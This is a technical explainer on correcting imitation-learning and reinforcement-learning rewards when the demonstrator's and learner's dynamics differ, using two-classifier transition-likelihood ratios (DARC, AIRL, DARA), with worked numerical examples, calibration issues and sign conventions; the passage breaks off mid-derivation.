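# Correcting Rewards for a Change of Dynamics with Transition-Likelihood Ratios

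## What goes wrong when the demonstrator's world and the learner's world respond differently to the same action?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from an expert's recorded demonstrations. Engineers use it when showing the right behaviour is easier than writing down a score for it, as in driving or handling objects. Most of its methods assume that the program's world will respond to actions as the expert's did, but often it does not. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of drivers who demonstrate on a closed test track for a controller that must then drive on city streets. In other cases, the expert is an intact robot and the learner has a broken joint, or the learner practises in a simulator with the wrong friction.

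One family of remedies uses transition-likelihood ratios. For each step the learner takes, these methods estimate how probable the outcome is in one world relative to the other. They then add the logarithm of that ratio to the learner's reward, or use the ratio itself to weight the data. They are meant to correct a problem in standard imitation methods, and explaining that problem requires a few definitions from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward.

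### Worlds, policies and rewards

The usual model of a world is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and a rule for where an episode starts. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. The dynamics P(s'|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s'. "Markov" means that this probability doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

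A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory τ, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with probability

p(τ) = p(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …

Policy and dynamics alternate in this product, so every recording carries traces of both.

The state-action distribution ρ_π(s,a), also known as the occupancy measure, says how often a policy meets each pair of state and action. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe it as the frequency one would count over infinitely many trajectories. With discounting, early steps weigh more:

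ρ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ=s, aₜ=a).

Within one world, a policy and its state-action distribution determine each other. Imitation methods rely heavily on this to recover the expert's policy by matching the expert's distribution. When the learner's world responds differently to the same actions, the same policy produces a different distribution, and there may be no policy that can produce the expert's distribution there.

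The simplest way to imitate is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a set of questions (states) with answers (actions) and trains a policy to predict the answers. Inverse reinforcement learning goes a step further back. It infers a reward function that would explain the expert's choices, and then trains a policy on that reward. The problem has no unique solution, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain: many policies can account for one set of demonstrations, and many rewards can account for one policy. The common way round the first ambiguity is the maximum-entropy model, in which the expert is most likely to follow high-reward trajectories but sometimes follows others:

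p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · exp(r(sₜ,aₜ)).

This is the undiscounted form. The learner looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The formula includes the dynamics, so applying it requires choosing either the demonstrator's or the learner's.

### Imitation with a discriminator

Adversarial imitation avoids writing the dynamics down at all. It borrows its design from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces samples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced the best-known version, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in 2016. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, break the procedure into a loop of three steps:

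1. Run the current policy and record the state-action pairs it meets.
2. Train a classifier, the discriminator D(s,a), to output the probability that a pair came from the expert and not from the learner.
3. Turn the discriminator's output into a reward, improve the policy on that reward, and start again.

It is worth seeing what the discriminator converges to. Suppose training uses equal numbers of expert and learner samples. At any one pair (s,a), the classifier's objective is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1−D), where ρ_E is the expert's state-action distribution. Setting the derivative ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1−D) to zero gives

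D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π).

If the expert spends 3% of its time on a pair and the learner 1%, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.75 there. Its logit, log D − log(1−D), equals log(ρ_E/ρ_π), here log 3 or about 1.1, so the discriminator gives the ratio of the two distributions without a separate estimate of either.

Fu and colleagues use exactly this quantity as the reward in their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL):

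reward = log D − log(1−D).

The reward is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner, negative where the learner goes more often, and zero everywhere once the two match. AIRL also gives the discriminator the form D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f is a learned function. Substituting this into the reward leaves f(s,a) − log π(a|s), so f acts as an inferred reward and the second term favours policies that spread probability over more actions. Fu and colleagues further split f into a reward and a shaping term, which matters for reusing rewards in new worlds. The reward formula sometimes appears in print with its sign reversed, including in the background section of the AIRL paper. If D is the probability that a sample came from the expert, the reversed formula would reward the learner for behaviour that the discriminator can distinguish from the expert's.

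A policy trained on this reward is minimising a Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q).

If a learner splits its time 0.5/0.5 between two pairs and an expert splits it 0.9/0.1, the KL divergence is 0.5·log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, changes if they are swapped, and is infinite if the learner puts any weight where the expert puts none. The average AIRL reward under the learner's distribution is Σ ρ_π log(ρ_E/ρ_π), which is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). Ghasemipour and colleagues proved this equivalence for AIRL and showed that GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is symmetric. *Learning from Observation*, a 2025 survey by Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, derives the same log-ratio reward but labels it GAIL.

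### A maze with a longer wall

P_D denotes the dynamics of the demonstrator's world, where the expert made the recordings, and P_L denotes the dynamics of the learner's world, where the learner has to act. *Off-Dynamics Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Hetero-Domain* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates a mismatch between the two with a maze in which a wall separates the start from the goal. The expert walks around the end of the wall, but the wall is longer in the learner's world.

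A small example grid has two rows of five cells, with the start at the left end of the top row and the goal at the left end of the bottom row. A wall runs between the rows from the left edge, covering three columns in the demonstrator's world and four in the learner's. The demonstrator reaches the goal in seven steps by going right three times, down through the gap at column four, and left three times. The learner's shortest route goes down at column five and takes nine steps. Both worlds have the same states, actions and goal, but moving down from the top cell of column four succeeds with probability 1 under P_D and 0 under P_L, where the learner bumps into the wall and stays put.

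A learner that replays the demonstrator's actions goes right three times, bumps into the wall, goes left three times, and ends up back at the start. A cloned policy, which picks its action from the current state, also fails, because at column four it pushes down against the wall forever. Kang and colleagues found the same problem in three more complex simulated tasks, a maze and two running robots with disabled joints. Expert policies run unchanged in the learner's version of each task all scored poorly. Fu and colleagues trained a policy with GAIL on a simulated four-legged "ant", where it came close to optimal, and then shrank and disabled two of the legs. The transferred policy did not move forward. It scored −58.8, against 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward with the damaged body.

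More demonstrations would not help. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, point out that the guarantees of classical imitation learning become vacuous under even a modest change of dynamics. If the expert would visit entirely different states in the two worlds, even infinite data from one cannot show what the expert would do in the other. The grid has a mild case of this problem, since the demonstrations never enter column five and so don't show what to do there.

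Even if the learner ignores the expert's actions and copies its states, it may be unable to make the same transitions. *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (2019) trains an imitator to follow the expert's state sequence as closely as it can. But the demonstrated sequence here includes a step from the top cell of column four to the cell below it, and no action makes that step under P_L. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) gives a starker example, in which an expert crosses a grid diagonally while the learner can move only horizontally and vertically. A good learner can still visit every cell the expert visited, but it cannot reproduce any of the expert's steps. A discriminator that looks at pairs of successive states could then reach perfect accuracy, and its rewards would no longer distinguish the learner's better attempts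 from its worse ones.

One can loosen the requirement and match only how often each state occurs. This allows detours, but it can also fail to distinguish different behaviours. Burnwal and colleagues note that an expert circling clockwise and a learner circling anticlockwise visit the same states equally often. In the longer-wall maze, a loose match might well succeed because the detour adds only two cells, but that depends on how heavily the method penalizes them.

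The wall also causes a problem for inverse reinforcement learning. If P_L is used in the maximum-entropy formula, the demonstrated trajectory has probability zero under every reward, because one factor in the product is zero. Adversarial imitation never evaluates that factor, so it fails without any sign of an error.

In the grid, if all steps count equally, each of the demonstrator's seven state-action pairs has frequency 1/7. The correct nine-step route shares six pairs with the demonstration. The other three (right at the top of column four, down and then left in column five) have ρ_E = 0, so log(ρ_E/ρ_π) is minus infinity for them and KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) for the correct route is infinite. A learner that goes right three times and then pushes down against the wall for its remaining six steps produces only pairs that occur in the demonstration, though one of them far too often. Its divergence is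 (1/3)·log(7/9) + (2/3)·log(14/3), or about 0.94. AIRL minimises this divergence, so its objective ranks the stuck learner above the one that reaches the goal.

Real discriminators are smooth and never output exactly zero, but the method still fails here. If the discriminator behaves as though the demonstrator spent one step in a thousand on each of the three unseen pairs, the correct route still has a divergence of about 1.4. Kang and colleagues observed matching behaviour in their continuous maze when they trained AIRL in the learner's world on the demonstrator's recordings. The agent lingered at the corner where the demonstrator had turned, which they attribute to the learned reward peaking there, at the spot nearest the goal.

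So the discriminator doesn't distinguish between two reasons the learner may differ from the expert. The learner may have chosen poor actions, or its dynamics may have prevented it from matching the expert. Training can fix only the first. A correction has to remove the effect of the second from the reward, which requires an estimate of how P_D and P_L differ. Two additional classifiers can provide that estimate.

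### Who may collect data, and where

Such an estimate needs samples of transitions from both worlds, and methods differ in where they may get them. *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats the most restrictive case for the demonstrator's world. The learner has the recordings and can act freely in its own world, but it can never act in the demonstrator's, so everything it knows about P_D comes from the expert's own paths. They argue that this is the normal situation, since a demonstration is much easier to store than the world it came from.

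In Kang and colleagues' setup, the demonstrator works in the real world and the learner trains in a simulator that it may use without limit, because real trials are expensive and can break the robot. The learner also runs its current policy in the demonstrator's world, once for every 30 simulator runs in the maze task and once for every 100 with the running robots. These runs provide data on P_D off the expert's path, which recordings of the expert alone cannot provide.

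In other setups, the simulator is only a place to practise. *Offline Imitation Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* (Jiang, Pang and Yu, 2020) assumes a few real demonstrations, an inaccurate simulator and no trials in the real world, but the finished policy has to run in the real world, where the demonstrator was. Goel and colleagues supplement the demonstrations with recordings of the same expert in the learner's world. These recordings show states but not actions, as dashcam footage would. Their learner is also allowed to stop when it cannot act reliably. Where several versions of the demonstrator's world are available, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose which one the expert should demonstrate in next, because expert time is scarce.

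The classifier-based correction comes from a setting with no demonstrator. In *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) start from a known reward and train a policy in a practice world, where experience is easy to collect, for use in a deployment world, where the policy can collect only a little. For example, aggressive driving that works on a dry racetrack may end badly on an icy road. Eysenbach and colleagues call the practice world "source" and the deployment world "target", as do Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*. Papers on imitation use the same two words for different roles.

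| Work | "Source" | "Target" | Where the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | practice world | deployment world | source |
| Guo and colleagues | practice world | deployment world | source |
| Kang and colleagues | demonstrator's world (P_D) | learner's world (P_L) | target |
| Liu and colleagues | demonstrator's world (P_D) | learner's world (P_L) | target |
| *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | demonstrator's world (P_D) | learner's world (P_L) | target |

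Because of this swap, copying a formula from one literature into the other can invert the ratio. "Log target minus log source" puts the world where the policy trains in the denominator in the first two rows and in the numerator in the rest.

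## How can two classifiers estimate a transition-likelihood ratio without a model of either world?

Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the ratio between P_D and P_L directly, by training two classifiers to tell samples from the two worlds apart. This avoids fitting a model of each world and dividing the probabilities the models give to an observed transition, which is hard when states are large. For the simulated ant in their experiments, a model would need a probability density over 111 numbers, whereas the ratio is a single number per transition. Their worlds were a practice world and a deployment world, but the derivation works for any pair.

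### Applying Bayes' rule twice

Pool the transitions from both worlds and label each one L (learner's world) or D (demonstrator's world). The transition classifier estimates P(L|s,a,s'), the probability that a transition in the pool came from the learner's world. The state-action classifier estimates P(L|s,a), the same probability before the outcome is known. Bayes' rule then gives

P_L(s'|s,a) = P(L|s,a,s') · P(s'|s,a) / P(L|s,a)

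P_D(s'|s,a) = P(D|s,a,s') · P(s'|s,a) / P(D|s,a).

The factor P(s'|s,a), without a subscript, is how often the outcome follows that state and action in the pooled data. It is the only factor that would require a model of the dynamics, and it cancels when one line is divided by the other. Taking logarithms leaves

log [P_L(s'|s,a) / P_D(s'|s,a)] = transition classifier's logit − state-action classifier's logit.

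The state and action alone give some odds that a sample came from the learner's world. Seeing the outcome multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio.

The subtraction also removes everything about how the data were gathered. Let n_L and n_D be the numbers of samples from the two worlds, and let ρ_L(s,a) and ρ_D(s,a) be the shares of each world's samples that have this state and action. With perfect classifiers,

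transition logit = log(P_L/P_D) + log(ρ_L/ρ_D) + log(n_L/n_D)

state-action logit = log(ρ_L/ρ_D) + log(n_L/n_D).

The last term in each line comes from the class priors, the proportions of the two labels in the pool. Methods that use a single classifier must correct for it explicitly. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) gives the rule for unbalanced classes, and *E-valuator* (2025) multiplies the classifier's odds by an estimate of the prior odds. After that correction, as *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out, over-sampling or under-sampling a class does not change the ratio. With two classifiers the correction is automatic, provided both train on the same mixture.

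Eysenbach and colleagues train both with cross-entropy, which charges a classifier minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Writing q for a classifier's output and E_L and E_D for averages over the stored samples from each world, the two losses are

loss(s,a,s') = −E_L[log q(L|s,a,s')] − E_D[log q(D|s,a,s')]

loss(s,a) = −E_L[log q(L|s,a)] − E_D[log q(D|s,a)].

(In print, the last term of the transition loss has the state-action classifier's parameters, evidently by mistake.) The losses average over each world's samples instead of summing them, so the two worlds count equally however many samples they have, and the log(n_L/n_D) term is zero in both logits. Minimising the losses point by point is the same calculation as for the discriminator in adversarial imitation. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) uses the same pair of losses on fixed datasets, and *MOBODY*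 (2025) adopts DARA's estimator unchanged.

### A worked example

Suppose an action succeeds with probability 0.9 in the demonstrator's world (P_D) and 0.3 in the learner's (P_L). The data contain 100 tries from the demonstrator's world, of which 90 succeed, and 50 from the learner's, of which 15 succeed.

| | Learner's world | Demonstrator's world | Logit for "learner's world" |
|---|---|---|---|
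| All tries | 50 | 100 | ln(50/100) = −0.69 |
| Successes | 15 | 90 | ln(15/90) = −1.79 |
| Failures | 35 | 10 | ln(35/10) = 1.25 |

For a success, the log-ratio is −1.79 − (−0.69) = −1.10, which is ln(0.3/0.9). For a failure, it is 1.25 − (−0.69), or about 1.95, which is ln(0.7/0.1). Neither classifier used the success probabilities. With the balanced losses above, the logits for a success would be −1.10 and 0, so their difference would be the same.

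The transition classifier alone would give −1.79 for a success, a ratio of one sixth when the true ratio is one third. The size of this error varies between actions because it depends on how often each world's data contain them. A constant error might not matter much, since adding the same amount to every step doesn't change the ranking of policies when episodes have a fixed length. But if the data also included an action that succeeds with probability 0.9 in both worlds, with 100 tries from the demonstrator's world and only 10 from the learner's, its true log-ratio would be zero, while the transition classifier would give ln(9/90) = −2.30. The unchanged action would then look worse than the one that changed. Balancing the classes doesn't help, because it adds the same ln(200/60) = 1.20 to both values. Subtracting the state-action classifier's logit for the unchanged action, ln(10/100) =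 −2.30, gives the correct value of zero.

### Leaving out a classifier, or the action

Eysenbach and colleagues tested this by removing the state-action classifier from their method. In the main test, on a simulated arm with seven joints, one of which doesn't respond in the deployment world, the version with only the transition classifier did considerably worse than the full method. They report that the same comparison supports this conclusion on their three other tasks: a running robot with a disabled joint, the ant with a disabled joint, and a running robot with a wall behind it. The evidence is learning curves from three random seeds per task, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

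Another shortcut is to leave out the action. Mutual alignment transfer learning (MATL), which Markus Wulfmeier, Ingmar Posner and Pieter Abbeel published in 2017, also changes the reward with a classifier, but that classifier takes states and not actions as input. Eysenbach and colleagues built a gridworld to show why the action matters. In one cell, the actions "up" and "down" have opposite effects in the two worlds. They collected the data with a policy that picks actions at random, so the agent leaves that cell upwards equally often in both worlds, and the pair (s,s') carries no information about which world it came from. Adding the action distinguishes the worlds, because "up" followed by a step down happens in only one of them. Their two-classifier method solved the task in 80% of trials, and MATL in 0%.

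The grid was designed to make a classifier that doesn't see actions fail, so the gap there is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. MATL also trailed on all four robot tasks, but its reward differs in other ways too, so those results don't isolate the effect of leaving out the action. The grid does show that two worlds with different dynamics can have the same statistics for P(s'|s).

### Too few samples from one world

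The formula is exact for perfect classifiers, but real classifiers have to learn from limited data. Deployment data are usually scarcer than practice data. Eysenbach and colleagues mostly collected one deployment step for every ten practice steps. In the worked example, with five tries from the learner's world instead of 50, the chance of seeing no success would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A classifier that fitted those data exactly would then estimate the log-ratio of a success as minus infinity. The problem is worse with continuous states, because no transition repeats exactly and a flexible network can memorise the label of each one.

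Eysenbach and colleagues' remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the classifiers' inputs during training, which makes nearby samples harder to tell apart. On the arm with the broken joint, their method performed poorly with little or no noise, probably because the classifiers overfitted, and with too much noise, probably because it hid real differences. They used a standard deviation of 1 for every task and did not tune it. Anyone applying the method to a new task therefore has to choose the noise level with too few deployment samples to guide the choice.

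Scarce data can also make the estimate uninformative. In *DmC*, Le Pham Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained DARA's classifiers on recordings of a simulated ant under two strengths of gravity. The large dataset came from a partly trained policy in one world and the small one from an expert in the other. The classifiers gave almost the same probability to every sample in the large dataset, and the resulting reward corrections were close to zero. Le Pham Van and colleagues attribute this to overfitting caused by the imbalance in dataset size. That is plausible, because if both classifiers confidently assign every sample in the large dataset to the world it came from, their outputs nearly cancel when subtracted. The difference in skill between the two policies may have contributed, because it lets a classifier identify the dataset from the state and action alone. A learned model of the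 deployment dynamics, taken from another method, BOSA, gave similarly uniform predictions, so replacing the classifiers with that model would not have solved the problem.

Several recent methods therefore change the estimator:

- Le Pham Van and colleagues train no network for it. For each transition in the large dataset they measure the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the small dataset and in the large one, and take the difference of the logarithms.
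- Xia, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning*, group transitions with similar next states and train a separate classifier on (s,a) within each group, correcting its odds for the number of samples from each world.
- Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation with Optimal Transport and Dataset Constraint*, also object that classifier-based methods still need a lot of deployment data. They match the datasets with optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to move one set of points onto another.

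The nearest-neighbour and grouped-classifier estimates gain stability by measuring a slightly different quantity. Distances between whole transitions (s,a,s') reflect how often each dataset contains the state and action, as well as what followed, and by Bayes' rule so do the odds of (s,a) given a similar next state. This may do no harm when the estimates are used to decide which recordings to keep, since samples far from the deployment data are less useful anyway. But using them to correct the reward would bring back the error of the single transition classifier.

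Simple estimators work when the inputs are small. *E-valuator* monitors AI agents using ratios estimated from a verifier's scores for their steps, and plain logistic regression needed only a few hundred labelled examples. In *Data Retrieval with Importance Weights for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, Xie, Chand and colleagues (2025) compress each sample to 16 or 32 numbers, then estimate a ratio of state-action densities by placing a smooth bump on every data point. They use the ratio to pick useful recordings from a large robot archive, with no change of dynamics. Dropping the archive's density from the denominator cut success on one assembly task from 84% to 61%, but on five other tasks the change ranged from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of six. They warn that this method becomes numerically unstable in higher dimensions, where classifiers have an advantage.

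### Confidence that is out of proportion

A classifier can sort samples well and still give bad ratios, because the correction depends on the size of its logits, not just their order. A classifier is calibrated if, among the samples to which it gives probability 0.8, 80% carry that label. Small departures from calibration matter most near 0 and 1. Raising an output from 0.99 to 0.999 barely affects accuracy, but it moves the logit from 4.6 to 6.9, a tenfold change in the odds. Errors in the two classifiers need not cancel. If the transition classifier in the worked example made its logits 50% too large in magnitude and the state-action classifier were perfect, the correction for a success would be −2.69 + 0.69 ≈ −2.0 instead of −1.10.

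Classifiers are often overconfident. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression is overconfident even when the data follow the logistic model and samples far outnumber parameters, and concludes that classifiers need calibrating after training. The usual method is to pass the classifier's output through an increasing function fitted to held-out data. *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026), which uses ratios to measure cosmic expansion from gravitational lenses, applies the same linear rescaling to every log-ratio and notes that a correction that varied by region would need a much larger calibration set. That is a drawback for transition ratios, since the two worlds may differ in only a few places.

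A calibrated classifier can still give the wrong ratio. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one can recalibrate a classifier whose ratio approximates the truth poorly. In the worked example, a third of the samples come from the learner's world, so a transition classifier that output one third for every sample would be perfectly calibrated. Together with a correct state-action classifier, it would give a log-ratio of zero for every sample, much as Le Pham Van and colleagues found with the ant.

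*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* lists other checks, including retraining the classifier several times to see whether the answers agree, and reweighting one set of samples by the ratio to see whether it reproduces the other. For transitions, a simple version of the reweighting check is to average the ratio P_L/P_D over outcomes in the demonstrator's world. The average must be 1 if every outcome possible under P_L is also possible under P_D. In the example, it is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.1 × 7 = 1. The transition classifier's odds alone average 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.5, which shows that the correction is missing. The constant classifier also passes this check, so the reweighted outcomes must match the learner's world in more than their total weight.

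Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that recalibration helps least when the effective sample size is low, which is when it is most needed. Effective sample size is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry the same information as the weighted ones. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrated ratios of state-action distributions, not of transitions, to estimate how well a policy would perform. The error fell in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and policy. When the results were sorted by effective sample size, the error fell by 80.8% where it was high and rose by 16.8% where it was low.

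### Worlds that are too easy to tell apart

If the data from the two worlds barely overlap, both classifiers can be nearly certain about every sample, and the log-ratio becomes a small difference between two large logits. Outputs of 0.0001 and 0.0002 have logits of −9.2 and −8.5, which differ by 0.7, enough to halve or double the ratio. The cross-entropy loss is nearly the same for both outputs, so training does little to get the difference right.

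Eysenbach and colleagues reduce this problem through the design of the networks. One network takes (s,a) and outputs the state-action logit. A second takes (s,a,s'), and its output is added to that logit to form the transition logit. Subtracting the state-action logit from the transition logit then leaves exactly the second network's output. The second network therefore only has to learn how much s' changes the logit, and does not have to reproduce a large number that the first network has learned separately.

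No design helps when the outcome alone reveals which world it came from. In the longer-wall maze, moving down from column four succeeds in only one of the two worlds, so the true log-ratio for that step is minus infinity. A trained classifier gives a finite number that depends on how long it trained and how noisy its inputs were. Liu, Zhang and Wang clip the log-ratio to between −10 and 10, which still allows a ratio of about 22,000 to one. *MOBODY* follows a benchmark's setting and multiplies the log-ratio by 0.1 before adding it to the reward. These measures limit the damage from a bad estimate, but they also weaken a correct one.

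Researchers who estimate ratios for other purposes have the same difficulty. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) cites experiments in which classifier-based ratios were severely biased when sample sizes were unequal or overlap was poor. The paper replaces the ratio g with 2g/(g+1), which can't exceed 2. In the worked example, the ratios of one third and 7 become 0.5 and 1.75. But the logarithm of this quantity still goes to minus infinity as g goes to zero, so using it would limit large bonuses but not large penalties. In 2020, Benjamin Rhodes, Kai Xu and Michael Gutmann proposed putting a chain of intermediate distributions between the original two, training a classifier for each short step, and adding up the log-ratios. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) instead uses flow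 models, which learn to turn noise gradually into data, but this method also works poorly when the distributions share little support. The paper recommends plotting histograms of the log-ratios for samples from each side, where extreme values reveal the problem. This check takes almost no effort and would work equally well for transitions.

### A policy that keeps changing

The ratio P_L/P_D depends only on the two worlds, but the data also depend on the policy that collected them. As the policy improves, it visits different states and chooses different actions, which changes the correct output of the state-action classifier. The formula holds for any mixture of old and new data as long as both classifiers have learned the same mixture. Suppose the demonstrator's-world data in the worked example double to 200 tries, and the transition classifier adjusts to the new data but the state-action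 classifier doesn't. The estimated log ratio for a success is then ln(15/180) − ln(50/100) = −1.79 instead of −1.10, although neither world has changed. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid this mismatch by updating both classifiers together at every iteration, on batches from both worlds' stored data.

As the policy changes, it can also reach states where the classifiers have had little training. In one run with the broken-joint arm, Eysenbach and colleagues trained in the practice world for 100,000 steps without applying the correction and recorded what it would have been. The average log-ratio of deployment to practice likelihood fell steadily as the policy learned to rely on the joint that would not work in deployment. Once they switched the correction on, the average climbed back, reaching zero after about a million steps. Most of that movement came from the change in behaviour, not from error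 in the estimate. But classifiers trained only once, on an early policy's data, would have had to classify transitions which that policy rarely made. A short initial phase without the correction made training slightly more stable, and its exact length mattered little.

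## Why add the log-ratio to the reward, and which way round does it go?

Eysenbach and colleagues want the policy's experience in the practice world to resemble good experience in the deployment world. When they write this goal as a divergence between two distributions over trajectories, the log-ratio appears as a term alongside the reward. They call the method Domain Adaptation with Rewards from Classifiers (DARC).

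### From a divergence to a reward

DARC builds on a view of reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains in detail. A world's dynamics and a reward function together define a desired distribution over trajectories, in which probability grows exponentially with total reward. This is the maximum-entropy model of inverse reinforcement learning, except that here the designer knows the reward and looks for the behaviour. For the deployment world it is

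p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · Πₜ P_deployment(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · exp(r(sₜ,aₜ)).

The policy trains in the practice world, so its own trajectories have the distribution

q(τ) = p(s₀) · Πₜ P_practice(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) · π(aₜ|sₜ).

DARC minimises KL(q‖p), the average of log q(τ) − log p(τ) over trajectories that the policy produces in the practice world. The starting-state terms cancel, and the constant that normalises p doesn't depend on the policy. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising

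E_q Σₜ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) − log π(aₜ|sₜ) + log P_deployment(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) − log P_practice(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ].

The first term is the ordinary reward. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more actions. Maximising reward plus entropy is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and several standard algorithms do it. In Levine's version, both distributions use the same dynamics, so the transition terms cancel and only reward and entropy remain. When the dynamics differ, the transition terms leave the log-ratio as an additional term.

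The order of p and q matters because KL(q‖p) is an average over q, which we can sample by running the policy in the practice world. KL(p‖q) would be an average over near-optimal trajectories in the deployment world, which nobody has yet. KL(q‖p) also penalises the policy heavily for doing things that are improbable under p, but much less for ignoring some of the good options, so the policy may settle on one good route out of several. This fits Eysenbach and colleagues' observation that DARC worked best on tasks the agent could solve in many ways in the practice world, only some of which suited the deployment world.

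The correction is negative for a transition that is more likely in practice than in deployment, positive for one that is more likely in deployment, and zero for one that is equally likely in both. In the longer-wall maze, suppose the practice world has the shorter wall, the deployment world has the longer one, and every step has a reward of −1. The direct route totals −7 and the detour −9, so an uncorrected policy learns the direct route and gets stuck in deployment, where the fourth step, down through the gap, is impossible. Once the classifiers' estimate of that step's correction falls below −2, the detour has the higher total, ignoring entropy. Eysenbach and colleagues ran a similar test in a gridworld with an obstacle that existed only in deployment. The uncorrected policy headed straight for the obstacle, and the corrected one went around it.

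The threshold of −2 depends on the units of the reward. If the reward for each step were −10, the correction would have to fall below −20 to have the same effect, and a clip at −10, like DARA's, would leave the blocked route looking better. Levine handles the same issue for entropy by dividing the reward in the exponent by a temperature α. Doing so here and multiplying the objective by α gives r − α log π + α(log P_deployment − log P_practice). DARC fixes α at 1 in its derivation, so choosing the scale of the reward also sets the strength of the correction, perhaps unintentionally.

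### The training loop

DARC alternates between collecting data, updating the classifiers and improving the policy:

1. Run the current policy in the practice world and store the transitions.
2. Less often, run it in the deployment world and store those transitions separately.
3. Update both classifiers on a batch from each store.
4. Take a batch of practice transitions and add the estimated log-ratio to each one's reward.
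5. Improve the policy on that batch with a maximum-entropy algorithm, and start again.

The deployment transitions train only the classifiers, not the policy directly, so nobody has to measure rewards in the deployment world. For step 5, Eysenbach and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm that learns from stored transitions, but any maximum-entropy algorithm would work.

### Which world goes on top

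In general, the dynamics we want to match go in the numerator of the ratio, and the dynamics that generate the samples go in the denominator. This follows from the derivation because the samples come from q, and minimising KL(q‖p) means maximising the average of log p − log q, which puts the dynamics in q in the denominator.

In imitation, the learner acts in its own world and tries to produce trajectories that would have been likely in the demonstrator's. Liu and colleagues minimise the same kind of divergence as DARC, with the learner's world supplying the samples, and arrive at log P_D − log P_L. Because the two papers use "source" and "target" for opposite roles, the same rule gives formulas that look like opposites:

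| Work | Samples come from | World to be resembled | Added term | In the paper's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eysenbach and colleagues | practice world | deployment world | log P_deployment − log P_practice | log target − log source |
| Liu and colleagues | learner's world | demonstrator's world | log P_D − log P_L | log source − log target |
| Kang and colleagues | demonstrator's world | learner's world | log P_L − log P_D | log target − log source |

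Kang and colleagues use the same labels as Liu and colleagues but the opposite sign, because they add the term to the demonstrations, inside the discriminator, and not to the learner's own samples. Their derivation sets r = f + log P_L − log P_D, where r is a reward that explains the expert in the demonstrator's world and f is the reward that the learner should use in its own. Rearranging gives f = r + log P_D − log P_L, so the learner's reward contains the same correction that Liu and colleagues add directly.

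### What the correction averages to

The action from the earlier worked example succeeds with probability 0.9 in one world and 0.3 in the other. Suppose that 0.9 is the practice world. The correction is then −1.10 for a success and 1.95 for a failure, as before. A failure earns a bonus because failures are more typical of the deployment world. But in practice nine attempts in ten succeed, so the average correction per attempt is

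0.9 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × 1.95 ≈ −0.79.

This is minus the KL divergence between the two worlds' next-state distributions. The same holds for any state and action:

E[log P_deployment − log P_practice] = −KL(P_practice(·|s,a) ‖ P_deployment(·|s,a)),

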